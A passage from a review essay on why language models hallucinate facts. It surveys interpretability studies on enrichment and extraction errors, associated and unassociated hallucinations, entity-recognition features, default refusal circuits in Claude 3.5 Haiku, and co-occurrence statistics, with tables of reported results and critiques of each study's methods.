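They first ran the model normally, recording y and the internal vectors. Then they added random noise to the subject's name and kept the noise samples that lowered y. Finally, they swapped single MLP or attention additions between the normal and noisy runs to see which ones changed y most. (The paper's description is inconsistent about the direction of the swap.)

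For enrichment errors, the additions with the largest effects came from lower MLP layers at the subject's name, while for extraction errors they came from attention in the upper layers, just before the answer. This pattern held in all three models and gives some support to the two-step account.

It is less clear what the noisy runs represent. According to the paper's main text, the researchers kept noise only if y fell below 1, which they describe as making the model truthful. But at y = 1, the wrong answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the right one. The appendix also gives an average fall from 11.7 to 2.3, which couldn't happen if every noisy run ended below 1. At 2.3, the wrong answer is about ten times as likely as the right one, down from roughly 120,000 times before the noise.

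Scrambling a name may weaken its connection to the wrong answer without helping the model recall the right one. In that case, the experiment has located the layers that give the wrong answer its advantage, but hasn't shown that the model would recall the true fact if those layers worked properly. The effects of single layers were also small, with the largest averages in the paper's charts around 1.5, out of a total fall of 9.4.

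Random noise is a questionable tool. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) raises the concern that it puts a model into states unlike any in its training, which could produce illusory results. Heimersheim and Nanda noted in 2024 that researchers hadn't used it much recently. The strength of the noise in this study is also uncertain. The main text gives three times the normal spread of the token vectors, which came to about 0.15 in Meng and colleagues' work, but the appendix gives a standard deviation of 1.

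Other evidence that attention contributes to errors is weak. In *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2024) switched off one whole attention layer at a time in four open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Without layer 3, the chat version of Llama-2 scored about two percentage points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions designed to attract false answers. Without layer 13 of 18, a small Gemma model scored about four points higher on another test. Switching off some of the middle layers made errors more common. Chance could produce a gain of about two points on 817 questions, particularly when it is the largest gain from 32 layers. Li and colleagues also didn't sort the errors by type.

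### Signs outside the recall process

If the two classes are real, they should also differ in ways that don't depend on the lens. Yu and colleagues compared four other measurements, averaged over the three models.

| | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the subject and the right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Link between the subject and the wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
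| Noise samples that left the wrong answer ahead | 86% | 45% |
| Entropy of the model's next-token probabilities | 4.54 | 4.76 |

They measured the links by taking the inner product of the subject and answer vectors before the first layer, so the numbers reflect associations between the tokens themselves. In extraction errors, the subject has stronger links to both the right and wrong answers, and its link to the wrong one is the stronger of the two. It makes sense that a model would confuse several places closely tied to the same name.

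Noise also corrected extraction errors much more often. The researchers think this is because the model has already retrieved the right answer and is only one step away from giving it. But the right answer may instead be a common word such as "English", which is a likely answer to many questions about language. Such a word could easily reach the top 1% for almost any name, and could become the model's answer once noise had scrambled the name. The error would then look like an extraction error on both measures even if the model had never stored the fact.

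The text accompanying the entropy figures states that the models are less certain in enrichment errors, but the table shows lower entropy for those errors. Lower entropy means that a model concentrates its probability on fewer answers, so it is more certain. The version that Yu and colleagues published in November 2024 has the same contradiction. Two numbers may be in the wrong columns, or the sentence may be wrong. Either way, the result isn't good evidence that uncertainty separates the two classes.

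### Training the model to recall the right answer

Yu and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a repair. In ordinary fine-tuning, training adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely at the model's output. Their method also adjusts what the lens decodes inside the model, by adding another term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

extra loss = − Σ ln p(right) − Σ ln [p(right) ÷ p(wrong)]

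The first sum runs over the MLP additions in layers 20 to 25, and the second over the attention additions in the same layers. Training therefore pushes the MLP layers to add more of the right answer and pushes attention to favour it over the wrong answer the model gave.

They tested the method on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and on TruthfulQA. They trained each model on the questions it had got wrong, together with the right answers, then tested it on GPT-4's rewordings of those questions and on other questions it had originally got right.

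| | Natural Questions, reworded | Natural Questions, previously right | TruthfulQA, reworded | TruthfulQA, previously right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8% | 82.3% | 44.1% | 96.5% |
| Llama-2, repair | 47.6% | 95.5% | 48.2% | 95.6% |
| Pythia, ordinary fine-tuning | 37.9% | 89.9% | 34.7% | 96.7% |
| Pythia, repair | 46.9% | 92.4% | 45.9% | 93.5% |
| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning | 34.4% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 92.3% |
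| GPT-J, repair | 43.8% | 89.4% | 49.7% | 95.8% |

The repair beat ordinary fine-tuning on the reworded questions every time, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and it usually did less damage to what the model could already answer. But the models still got more than half of the reworded questions wrong, even though they had seen the answers in training. The researchers didn't test whether the repair would help with questions whose answers they hadn't supplied. Two of the methods they compared it with, giving the model five worked examples and changing how it chooses its words, scored lower, which isn't surprising because neither involves training on the answers.

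The repair is also a poor test of the theory behind it. The researchers had traced enrichment errors to lower MLP layers, but they trained layers 20 to 25, which are in the upper half of all three models. They also applied the same repair to every error without classifying it first. A stronger test would repair the MLP layers and attention separately, and check whether each repair mainly fixed the errors that the theory attributes to that component.

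### Following the wrong answer

Cheang and colleagues examined the answer the model actually gave, so they didn't have to find the right answer inside the model. They published the study in October 2025 and a revised version in July 2026. They ran the main experiments on Llama-3-8B and repeated them on Mistral-7B.

The questions ask who a person's father, mother or spouse is, and when the person was born, because these answers are hard to guess. They leave out relations such as citizenship, because a name often hints at the answer. All the subjects are people, which avoids problems such as two songs with the same title.

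For each question, they blocked attention from the subject's name and compared the model's probabilities before and after. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing. It reaches its maximum, 1 with logarithms to base 2, if the model no longer gives any probability to the answers it considered before.

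A wrong answer counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence was above a threshold, because the answer depended on the subject, and as an unassociated hallucination if its divergence was below it. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations, so 84% of its errors were unassociated. Dependence on the subject is a matter of degree, so a different threshold would give a different percentage.

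In early layers, the vectors at the subject's name were also shorter for unassociated errors than for associated ones. An MLP layer adds less when its input overlaps less with the directions its weights respond to most strongly, and its input at the names in unassociated errors overlapped less with those directions. Cheang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model hadn't learned enough about those people in training.

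In the middle layers, attention carried about as much information from the name for associated errors as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated errors. In early layers, the vectors at the final position were all very similar, with a cosine similarity of around 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors. The vectors for unassociated errors stayed more similar because they received little information about the person and still mostly reflected the wording of the question, which was the same each time.

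The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate, with 1 for a clean split and about 0 for complete overlap. In Llama-3-8B, the score for correct answers was 0.40 against unassociated errors and 0.002 against associated errors.

Some of these differences follow from how the researchers sorted the errors. They defined associated errors as those that change when attention from the name is blocked, so it is unsurprising that more information flows from the name in those cases. The more important finding is that correct answers and associated errors overlap so thoroughly at the final position, which the sorting doesn't explain. This overlap suggests that much the same recall process can produce either a true fact or a false one.

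The researchers divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views and found that associated errors were more common among popular subjects. This supports the interpretation above, because a model has to have learned something about a person before it can confuse one fact about them with another.

### Detecting the errors and training the model to decline

If unassociated errors look different inside the model, a detector should be able to find them. Cheang and colleagues trained simple probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 more of each. They also tried three signals that don't require access to the model's vectors. They scored everything by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random error above a random correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

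| What the detector used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors at the end of the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the final position to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Vector at the final position, last layer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| The subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

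The subject's page views alone separated unassociated errors from correct answers well, which supports the idea that these errors are mostly about obscure people. Neither page views nor the probability of the answer separated associated errors from correct answers. The best probe for associated errors scored 0.69 in Llama-3-8B and 0.63 in Mistral-7B. Both scores are clearly above chance, so the vectors contain some information about whether an answer is true, but not much that these probes could use.

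At a moderate setting, the best probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. A probe trained and tested on a mixture of both kinds of error had an AUROC of about 0.8. A combined score can hide that a detector works well on one kind of error and poorly on the other, so the researchers recommend reporting the two separately.

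Training the model to decline ran into the same difficulty. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each wrong answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. That was about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly.

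A second model, fine-tuned on associated errors instead, declined to answer only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors. Apparently the associated errors had too little in common for the model to learn a general rule from them.

If the rates from the small test carried over to the original 12,293 questions, we estimate that a model given the first kind of training would answer about 4,800 of them, and 51% of its answers would be correct, up from 29%. But it would also withhold about 1,000 correct answers, and associated errors, which are harder to detect, would make up 43% of its remaining errors, up from 16%.

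These results come from giving short factual prompts to two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Cheang and colleagues didn't test longer answers or ask the models to state how confident they were.

### Why the two studies disagree

The 78% and the 84% are compatible because they measure different things. Yu and colleagues checked whether the right answer had appeared at the subject's name, while Cheang and colleagues checked whether the wrong answer depended on that name. An error's result on one test doesn't determine its result on the other.

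The choice of facts probably matters as much. The names of languages, countries and continents are common words with many loose associations, so the right one can easily reach the top 1% at a subject's name even if the model has never stored the fact, which raises the share of extraction errors. Questions about a father's name or a birth date raise the share of unassociated errors, because there are thousands of possible answers and a model that hasn't learned the right one can use little besides the form of the question. Llama-3-8B is the newer model, yet it answered only 29% of its questions correctly, compared with 50% for Llama-2 on the ParaRel sentences, so its questions were presumably much harder.

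Combining the two tests gives four kinds of error. Neither study ran the other's test, so the table below is a reconstruction, and its examples illustrate what would belong in each cell.

| | The wrong answer depends on the subject (associated) | The wrong answer barely depends on the subject (unassociated) |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer surfaces at the name (extraction) | "Honolulu" ranks high at Obama's name, but "Chicago" has more support, and the model gives it as his birthplace. | "Sweden" ranks high at the name Anti Cimex, but the model answers "France", as it would for many other names. |
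| The right answer never surfaces (enrichment) | The model has learned about Obama's career but not his birth, and answers "Chicago". | The model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, and answers "Portland". |

Llama-2 completed "Anti Cimex, developed in" with "France", and the lens test classified this as an extraction error. We can only guess whether the answer depended on the name. If it didn't, the error fits neither of the usual descriptions, a missing fact or mixed-up facts, because the model had the right fact and didn't confuse it with another fact about the same subject. Each of the other three examples fits at least one of these descriptions.

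These two studies don't show how common each combination is. Noise on the subject's name overturned extraction errors more often than enrichment errors, which hints that extraction errors depend more on the name and so tend to be associated. The entropy figures suggest the opposite. Cheang and colleagues found that the model spread its probability more widely in unassociated errors. If enrichment errors were mostly unassociated, they should have higher entropy than extraction errors, but in Yu and colleagues' table they have lower entropy. Running both tests on the same questions could settle the matter, preferably with a better lens and with decoys of the same type as the right answer.

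In much larger models, the more common errors may be those where the model has stored the right answer but fails to produce it. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on the Wikipedia facts they tested to failures of recall. They found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the original text, but only 74% when the question reversed it. Reversing the order didn't make multiple-choice questions harder, so the models could often recognise an answer that they had failed to produce.

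Letting a model reason before it answered also helped much more with facts it had stored. Reasoning models recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. This is good evidence that the stored facts were retrievable. But Calderon and colleagues judged the models only by their answers, so their results can't show whether the right answer was lost during enrichment or extraction.

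## Why does a model answer when it holds no facts about the subject?

A base model given the words "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" names a city because sentences like that in its training text nearly always continue with one. This pattern doesn't explain why the model picks a particular city, or why an assistant trained to admit ignorance will decline one such question and invent an answer to the next.

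### Guesses from the name and from the sentence

Saynova and colleagues separated recall from other ways of reaching an answer. They asked a model each question in several wordings and looked at its three most likely answers each time. They classed an answer of the right type as guesswork if it appeared for fewer than five wordings. A model guessing at a birthplace might favour one city after "was born in" and another after "is originally from".

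A model can give the same answer consistently without having memorised it. To collect such answers, the researchers used a name generator to invent people, about whom a model can't have memorised anything. If the model keeps giving the same answer about an invented person, it must be using some cue in the prompt. The name may contain the answer or sound as though it comes from a particular country, or the sentence may favour one answer whoever it is about. For example, a model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "London" often follows "was born in" in its training text.

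These answers also look different inside the model. In GPT-2, blocking attention from the final position to the subject's name cut the probability of a recalled fact by about 80%, but that of a guess by only about 40%. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence cut the probability of a guess by about 50%. For the consistent answers about invented people, blocking the name made little or no difference. This is surprising, because guesses based on how a name sounds must use the name. But the average also includes guesses based on the rest of the sentence, which may hide the effect.

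A small classifier used causal tracing results to sort predictions into recall, shortcuts, guesswork and ordinary non-factual text. It was right 72% to 78% of the time in the three models, compared with 25% by chance. Saynova and colleagues found that their filters had missed some shortcuts, so the labels are imperfect. When they averaged the tracing results over an equal mix of recall, shortcuts and guesses, the average looked like real recall, although two-thirds of the answers were not recall.

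Guesswork is probably close to what Cheang and colleagues call an unassociated hallucination, but the 40% drop suggests that even a guess is often based partly on the subject's name.

### The default answer that fine-tuning teaches

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, and this changes what it falls back on. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how. Suppose the fine-tuning examples include questions about people the base model has learned nothing about. Training has little to build on when it tries to connect each of these questions to its answer. It can still reduce the loss by teaching the model what the answers to such questions usually look like. The best response that ignores the question altogether is

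P_unf = arg min_P Σ L(P, sᵢ)

Here P is a set of probabilities over possible responses, the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, and L measures how badly P fits each example's target sᵢ. Kang and colleagues call this response an intelligent "blind guess". They predicted that as new questions became less familiar to a fine-tuned model, its responses would move towards this guess.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of data from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In one version, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both resulting models favoured the right letter on familiar new questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first model spread its probability evenly over the four letters, while the second moved towards an even split between B and C. Nothing in the content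 of the new questions favoured B or C, so the second model must have learned this preference from the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

They then repeated the test with open-ended trivia questions. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. A model fine-tuned on the true answers to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that response more often instead. A third model was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but not specifically for unfamiliar questions, and how often it declined was unrelated to familiarity. The training data therefore needs to pair "I don't know" with questions that the model being trained, rather than some other model, can't answer.

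The same thing happened with reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model for its responses instead of giving it answers to copy. In one version, a right answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" each cost 3. In the other, "I don't know" cost nothing. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

Under the first rule, declining scores −3, and answering has a higher expected score whenever p, the probability of being correct, is above zero. Under the second, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if p is above 60%. On unfamiliar questions, models trained under the first rule increasingly guessed at random, while those trained under the second increasingly declined. This experiment provides some of the evidence missing from Kalai and colleagues' work, which argued that scoring rewards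 guessing but did not train models to test it.

It may also explain why fine-tuning on new facts makes a model less accurate on other questions, as Gekhman and colleagues found. Training on new facts may teach the model to give plausible answers to unfamiliar questions.

The evidence for the blind guess is strongest on the multiple-choice questions, where the researchers could compare the model's probabilities with the ones they had predicted. On the trivia questions, they only counted right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and didn't check whether the wrong answers followed the pattern of the unfamiliar examples. They also assume that the model can tell an unfamiliar question from a familiar one, but don't identify what inside the model does this.

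### Directions that respond to familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a possible explanation. They worked mainly with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked each model for several facts about each one. They labelled a subject "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

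The researchers acknowledge that these labels are rough. A model may correctly guess two facts about a city it has learned nothing about, or it may have learned a lot about a film but none of the facts in the test.

They then ran sparse autoencoders on the vector at the last token of each name, looking for directions that were active on one group and silent on the other. For a direction that signals unknown subjects, the separation score is

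s = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

A direction active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. The researchers wanted directions that worked for every type of subject, so they ranked them by their lowest score across the four types. They also excluded any direction active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text. The best scores rose through the early layers, peaked at around layer 9 and then levelled off.

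The strongest directions in the smaller Gemma model were active across different kinds of subject. One was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" directions were also more active, and the "known" directions less active, on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. These directions are called entity-recognition features because they indicate whether the model recognises the named subject.

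To find out whether the features affect what the model does, the researchers used steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the model's vectors as it runs:

new vector = old vector + α × direction

The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown subjects of each type. The model normally declined some of them, but it declined almost all of them when the researchers added the "unknown" direction. Adding that direction also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. In one case, it made the model invent an answer to a question it had previously declined, about a made-up athlete named Wilson Brown.

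Steering of this kind tests whether a direction is enough to cause refusals. To test whether refusals also depend on it, the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than steering because it doesn't push the model into an unusual state.

The features also affect recall. The attention heads that extract the answer normally attend more to known names than to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction at a known name reduced their attention to it, and adding the "known" direction increased their attention. An unrecognised name therefore seems to make a refusal more likely and weaken answer extraction. If the model doesn't refuse, it has to answer with little information from the name, which fits the weak flow of information that Cheang and colleagues measured in unassociated errors.

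The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, so they may not carry over to models many times larger.

The researchers found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, which has no particular tendency to decline questions. Yet the same directions controlled refusals in the chat model, so fine-tuning had apparently made use of a signal already present in the base model.

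### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They trained a second network with 30 million features to stand in for Haiku's MLP layers, which let them see which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt. The resulting diagram describes the stand-in network, so they treated it as a hypothesis about Haiku and tested it by changing features in Haiku itself.

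One of their prompts was about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. When Haiku ran as a base model, without conversation formatting, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport he plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of a sports figure by that name.

The word "sport" in the question activated features that pushed the model towards naming a sport, as it presumably would have in the base model. But "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information, pushed harder in the other direction. They got their input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the assistant leans towards declining by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this tendency, and they too seemed to be active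 by default whenever a name appeared.

The researchers then asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays. His name activated features specific to him, which activated more general features for known subjects and known answers. These general features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

A default like this is practical because there are countless names a model has never learned anything about, and it would be hard to learn a separate response to each. It is simpler to treat every name as unfamiliar until something the model has learned about it overrides the default.

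The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to make the model decline.

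### A familiar name and a missing fact

Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, shows how this mechanism can fail. When asked to name one of his papers, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers who did the tracing, the model declined to answer.

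For Batson, none of the "known answer" features that the researchers had identified were active, and the "can't answer" features determined the response. For Karpathy, several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

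So recognising the researcher seems to have switched off the model's default of declining to answer, although it had no suitable paper to name. The features connected with his field could still point to a plausible one. This error would have been less likely with a less famous researcher, because the default would have stayed on.

Word order partly explains why recognising a name leads a model to answer a question about one particular fact. In "When was the player LeBron James born?", the word "born" comes after the name, so the signal at the name can reflect how much the model has learned about James but not whether it has learned his birth date. Word order can't be the full explanation, because in the Karpathy question the words "paper written by" come before his name. Perhaps the signal is also a useful shortcut, since a model can answer most of the questions users ask about most of the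 people it recognises.

The fact may not have been missing in this case. The main evidence that Haiku couldn't name a real paper by Karpathy is that it named a wrong one, but it may have stored one of his papers and failed to retrieve it. The mechanism would work the same way in either case, because recognising the name only lets the model answer and doesn't check whether the answer is right.

### Recognising a name without having the fact

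Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared recognition and knowledge directly, using four sizes of a Polish model called Bielik. He asked who each of 126 athletes was. A third of them were famous, a third were real but obscure, and a third were invented. A linear probe on the model's vectors separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly at every size. Getting the facts right was another matter:

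| Bielik model | Probe's AUROC, famous against invented | Famous athletes fully correct, strict judge | Famous athletes fully correct, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The strict counts exaggerate the problem because all five sampled answers had to be right and the judge made no allowance for answers cut off by a length limit. But the lenient counts show the same rise with model size.

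The probe's scores may also be inflated, since it is easy to tell a famous athlete from an invented person. The spelling of invented names might also make them easy to detect. Brzezinka checked for this by comparing famous athletes with obscure real ones, and the probe did just as well. But he found that the models' vectors distinguished obscure names from invented ones better than chance, so something other than fame must contribute a little.

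He then found only two refusals and one hedged answer among 2,520 answers, 1,680 of which were about obscure or invented athletes. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but the rate is still extremely low. The models had a nearly perfect internal signal for an unfamiliar name, yet it had almost no effect on whether they answered. Evidently, recognizing that a name is unfamiliar doesn't lead a model to decline unless training connects the two, as it apparently did in Gemma and Haiku.

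It is less clear whether models also carry a signal about whether a particular answer is right. Among the famous athletes, Brzezinka found no measure that reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. The probe reached 0.93 in the largest model, but he treats that result as suggestive because the wrong group had only nine athletes. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a direction that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, excluding questions the model declined to answer. The best one in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary news text about matters that were undisclosed or still under investigation.

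In a more favourable result, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on a Llama model predicted which PopQA questions the model would fail to answer correctly about 25 percentage points better than the best method that used only the text of the prompt. The advantage was still about 21 points after excluding the 62.9% of questions that the model declined, so the probe was not simply detecting refusals. However, many PopQA questions are about obscure subjects, so the probe may partly have been detecting unfamiliar names again.

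### How much the interventions establish

Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma by adding a vector about twice as long as the original one. If the two are at right angles, the original makes up only a fifth of the new vector's squared length. The result therefore shows that a very large push in this direction causes refusals, but it is less certain that the direction's normal, much smaller activity does the same. Lindsey and colleagues also had to use interventions large compared with the features' normal activity, and they conclude that the features they found are only part of the mechanism.

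Because their diagrams take Haiku's attention patterns as given, they also can't show whether recognising a name changes how much the model attends to it, the effect Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. The Batkin and Karpathy cases show that this mechanism can operate in Haiku, but they don't show what share of Haiku's wrong answers it explains.

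*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports a later experiment in which steering Bielik could suppress abstention as easily as induce it. This result supports the idea that abstention depends on something researchers can increase or decrease, but it has the same limits as other steering results.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, arrived at a rather different picture. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families, and measured each model's leaning just before it produced its first token:

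Δ = highest score of a token that starts an answer − highest score of a token that starts an admission of ignorance

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so the models did respond to the difference. But Δ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average.

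They then added up the contributions to Δ from successive layers. Over about the first 80% of the network, the total moved towards answering, even when the model ended up declining. Most of the push towards abstention came in later layers and was often too weak to reverse the total. In Haiku, by contrast, the assistant tends to decline by default, and recognising a name removes that tendency.

Both accounts may be right about their own cases. Haiku is a different model with different training, and Nguyen and colleagues asked questions that had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information, rather than questions about unfamiliar people. They state that their study doesn't cover wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, such as where Brenda Johnston was born.

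Another of their results complicates the account in which an early push toward answering overcomes a late correction. When they removed the components they call commitment-promoting, switches from declining to answering far outnumbered switches the other way, 31.7% against 3.4%. Under that account, models should have declined more. The result is less surprising given how they sorted the components. A component counts as commitment-promoting if it raises Δ more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so it may push against answering when there is no answer. Some of these components may therefore help separate the questions a model can answer from those it can't, much as recognition does.

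### Unfamiliar names in newer tests

How often a model declines still depends heavily on its training. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares models on their descriptions of subjects. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both got 38.8% right, but Llama gave a false description for 30.0% of the subjects and Gemma for 58.7%. Llama declined to describe about 31%, and Gemma under 3%. Ferrando and colleagues found entity-recognition features in both models, so having the features evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use them to decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split when it asked a panel of models about people. Some often declined, while others always produced a confident biography.

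A model can also mistake an unfamiliar name for a familiar one. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested whether models recognise public figures and included invented names as a control. Two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of the invented names as specific people. We can't inspect these models to see whether anything like a "known entity" feature was active, but we would expect false claims like these if it were.

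The wording of the question also matters. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), models often acknowledge that an invented concept doesn't exist when asked whether it exists, but are more likely to make something up when the question assumes it exists and asks what it means. So a model may be able to report that something is unfamiliar and still invent an answer when the question assumes it is real. Ferrando and colleagues saw a related weakness in Gemma. When they asked whether it was sure it knew a subject, it leaned towards "Yes" even for subjects it didn't know.

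A model may decline a question about an invented name more readily than one about an obscure real name. *HalluHard* (2026) suggests this is because invented items usually don't appear consistently in the training text, while obscure real ones have often left a few traces. Those traces give a guess some chance of being right, and training tends to reward guessing. If other models work as Haiku does, the traces might also make a name familiar enough to weaken the default refusal, even though they contain too little to answer the question.

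## How does a familiar subject or name lead to the wrong fact?

A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" identifies the right person but gives a wrong fact about him. A familiar name can also lead to a true fact about someone else. If a user asks where the computer scientist Michael Jordan was born, a model may give the basketball player's birthplace. Both are mixed-fact errors, but they can arise at different points. The model may confuse Obama's attributes when it selects an answer, and it may confuse the two Jordans earlier, while it is processing the name.

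### Words that often appear with a name

Obama's name and "Chicago" appear together in a great many documents, and a model might simply prefer the word it has seen most often with the name. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested this idea on GPT-J and three smaller models. The developers trained all four on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text, so the researchers could count how many documents mention both a subject and a possible answer. These are some of GPT-J's errors:

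| Fact in question | GPT-J's answer | Documents with both | Right answer | Documents with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell's birthplace | London | 246 | Detroit | 19 |
| Yutaka Abe's place of death | Tokyo | 43 | Kyoto | 14 |
| Owner of Bell Labs | Google | 5,167 | Nokia | 1,744 |
| Country of origin of *La Promesse* | France | 3,420 | Belgium | 87 |

GPT-J's wrong answer had a higher count than the right one in 38% of its errors. The researchers grouped the errors by how many of the documents about the subject contain the right answer.

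| Documents about the subject that contain the right answer (average) | Errors in which the wrong answer had the higher count | Documents about the subject that contain the wrong answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 42% |
| 72% | 15% | 38% |
| 37% | 42% | 37% |
| 18% | 56% | 31% |
| 9% | 70% | 29% |
| 5% | 78% | 30% |
| 2% | 85% | 26% |
| 1% | 95% | 26% |

Part of the rise in the middle column is simple arithmetic. No word can appear in more than 100% of the documents, so the first figure has to be zero, and when the right answer appears in only 1% of them, many words appear more often. The last column is more informative. Even for the rarest facts, GPT-J's wrong answers appeared in about a quarter of the documents about the subject, so the model was mostly not picking words at random.

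GPT-J may have learned a link between Tim Mitchell and London, or it may favour "London" because the word is common everywhere. The analysis of the errors can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't adjust for how common each word is. Counts also can't explain the other 62% of the errors, in which the wrong answer didn't have a higher count than the right one.

Counts do predict many correct answers. The researchers built a crude system that always chose the answer with the highest count from a list of answers that fit the relation. It got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did when limited to the same list. A model could therefore do well on this test by following the strongest association, and would go wrong mainly where that association is not the correct answer.

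All of this evidence is correlational, because Kang and Choi didn't retrain GPT-J without the documents that link a name to a wrong answer. Kandpal and colleagues did delete documents and retrain a model, which showed that its right answers depended on them. In Kang and Choi's fine-tuning experiments, facts that were rare in the Pile remained harder for the models to learn even when the fine-tuning examples stated them outright. Leaving out the half of the examples with the strongest links between subject and answer helped GPT-J learn the remaining rare facts, but it learned common facts less well. The change made almost no difference to facts outside the fine-tuning set.

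In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu offer a reason for results like this. They argue that a model fine-tuned on a small amount of text tends to learn which words occur together instead of the fact that connects them.

### How the scores add up

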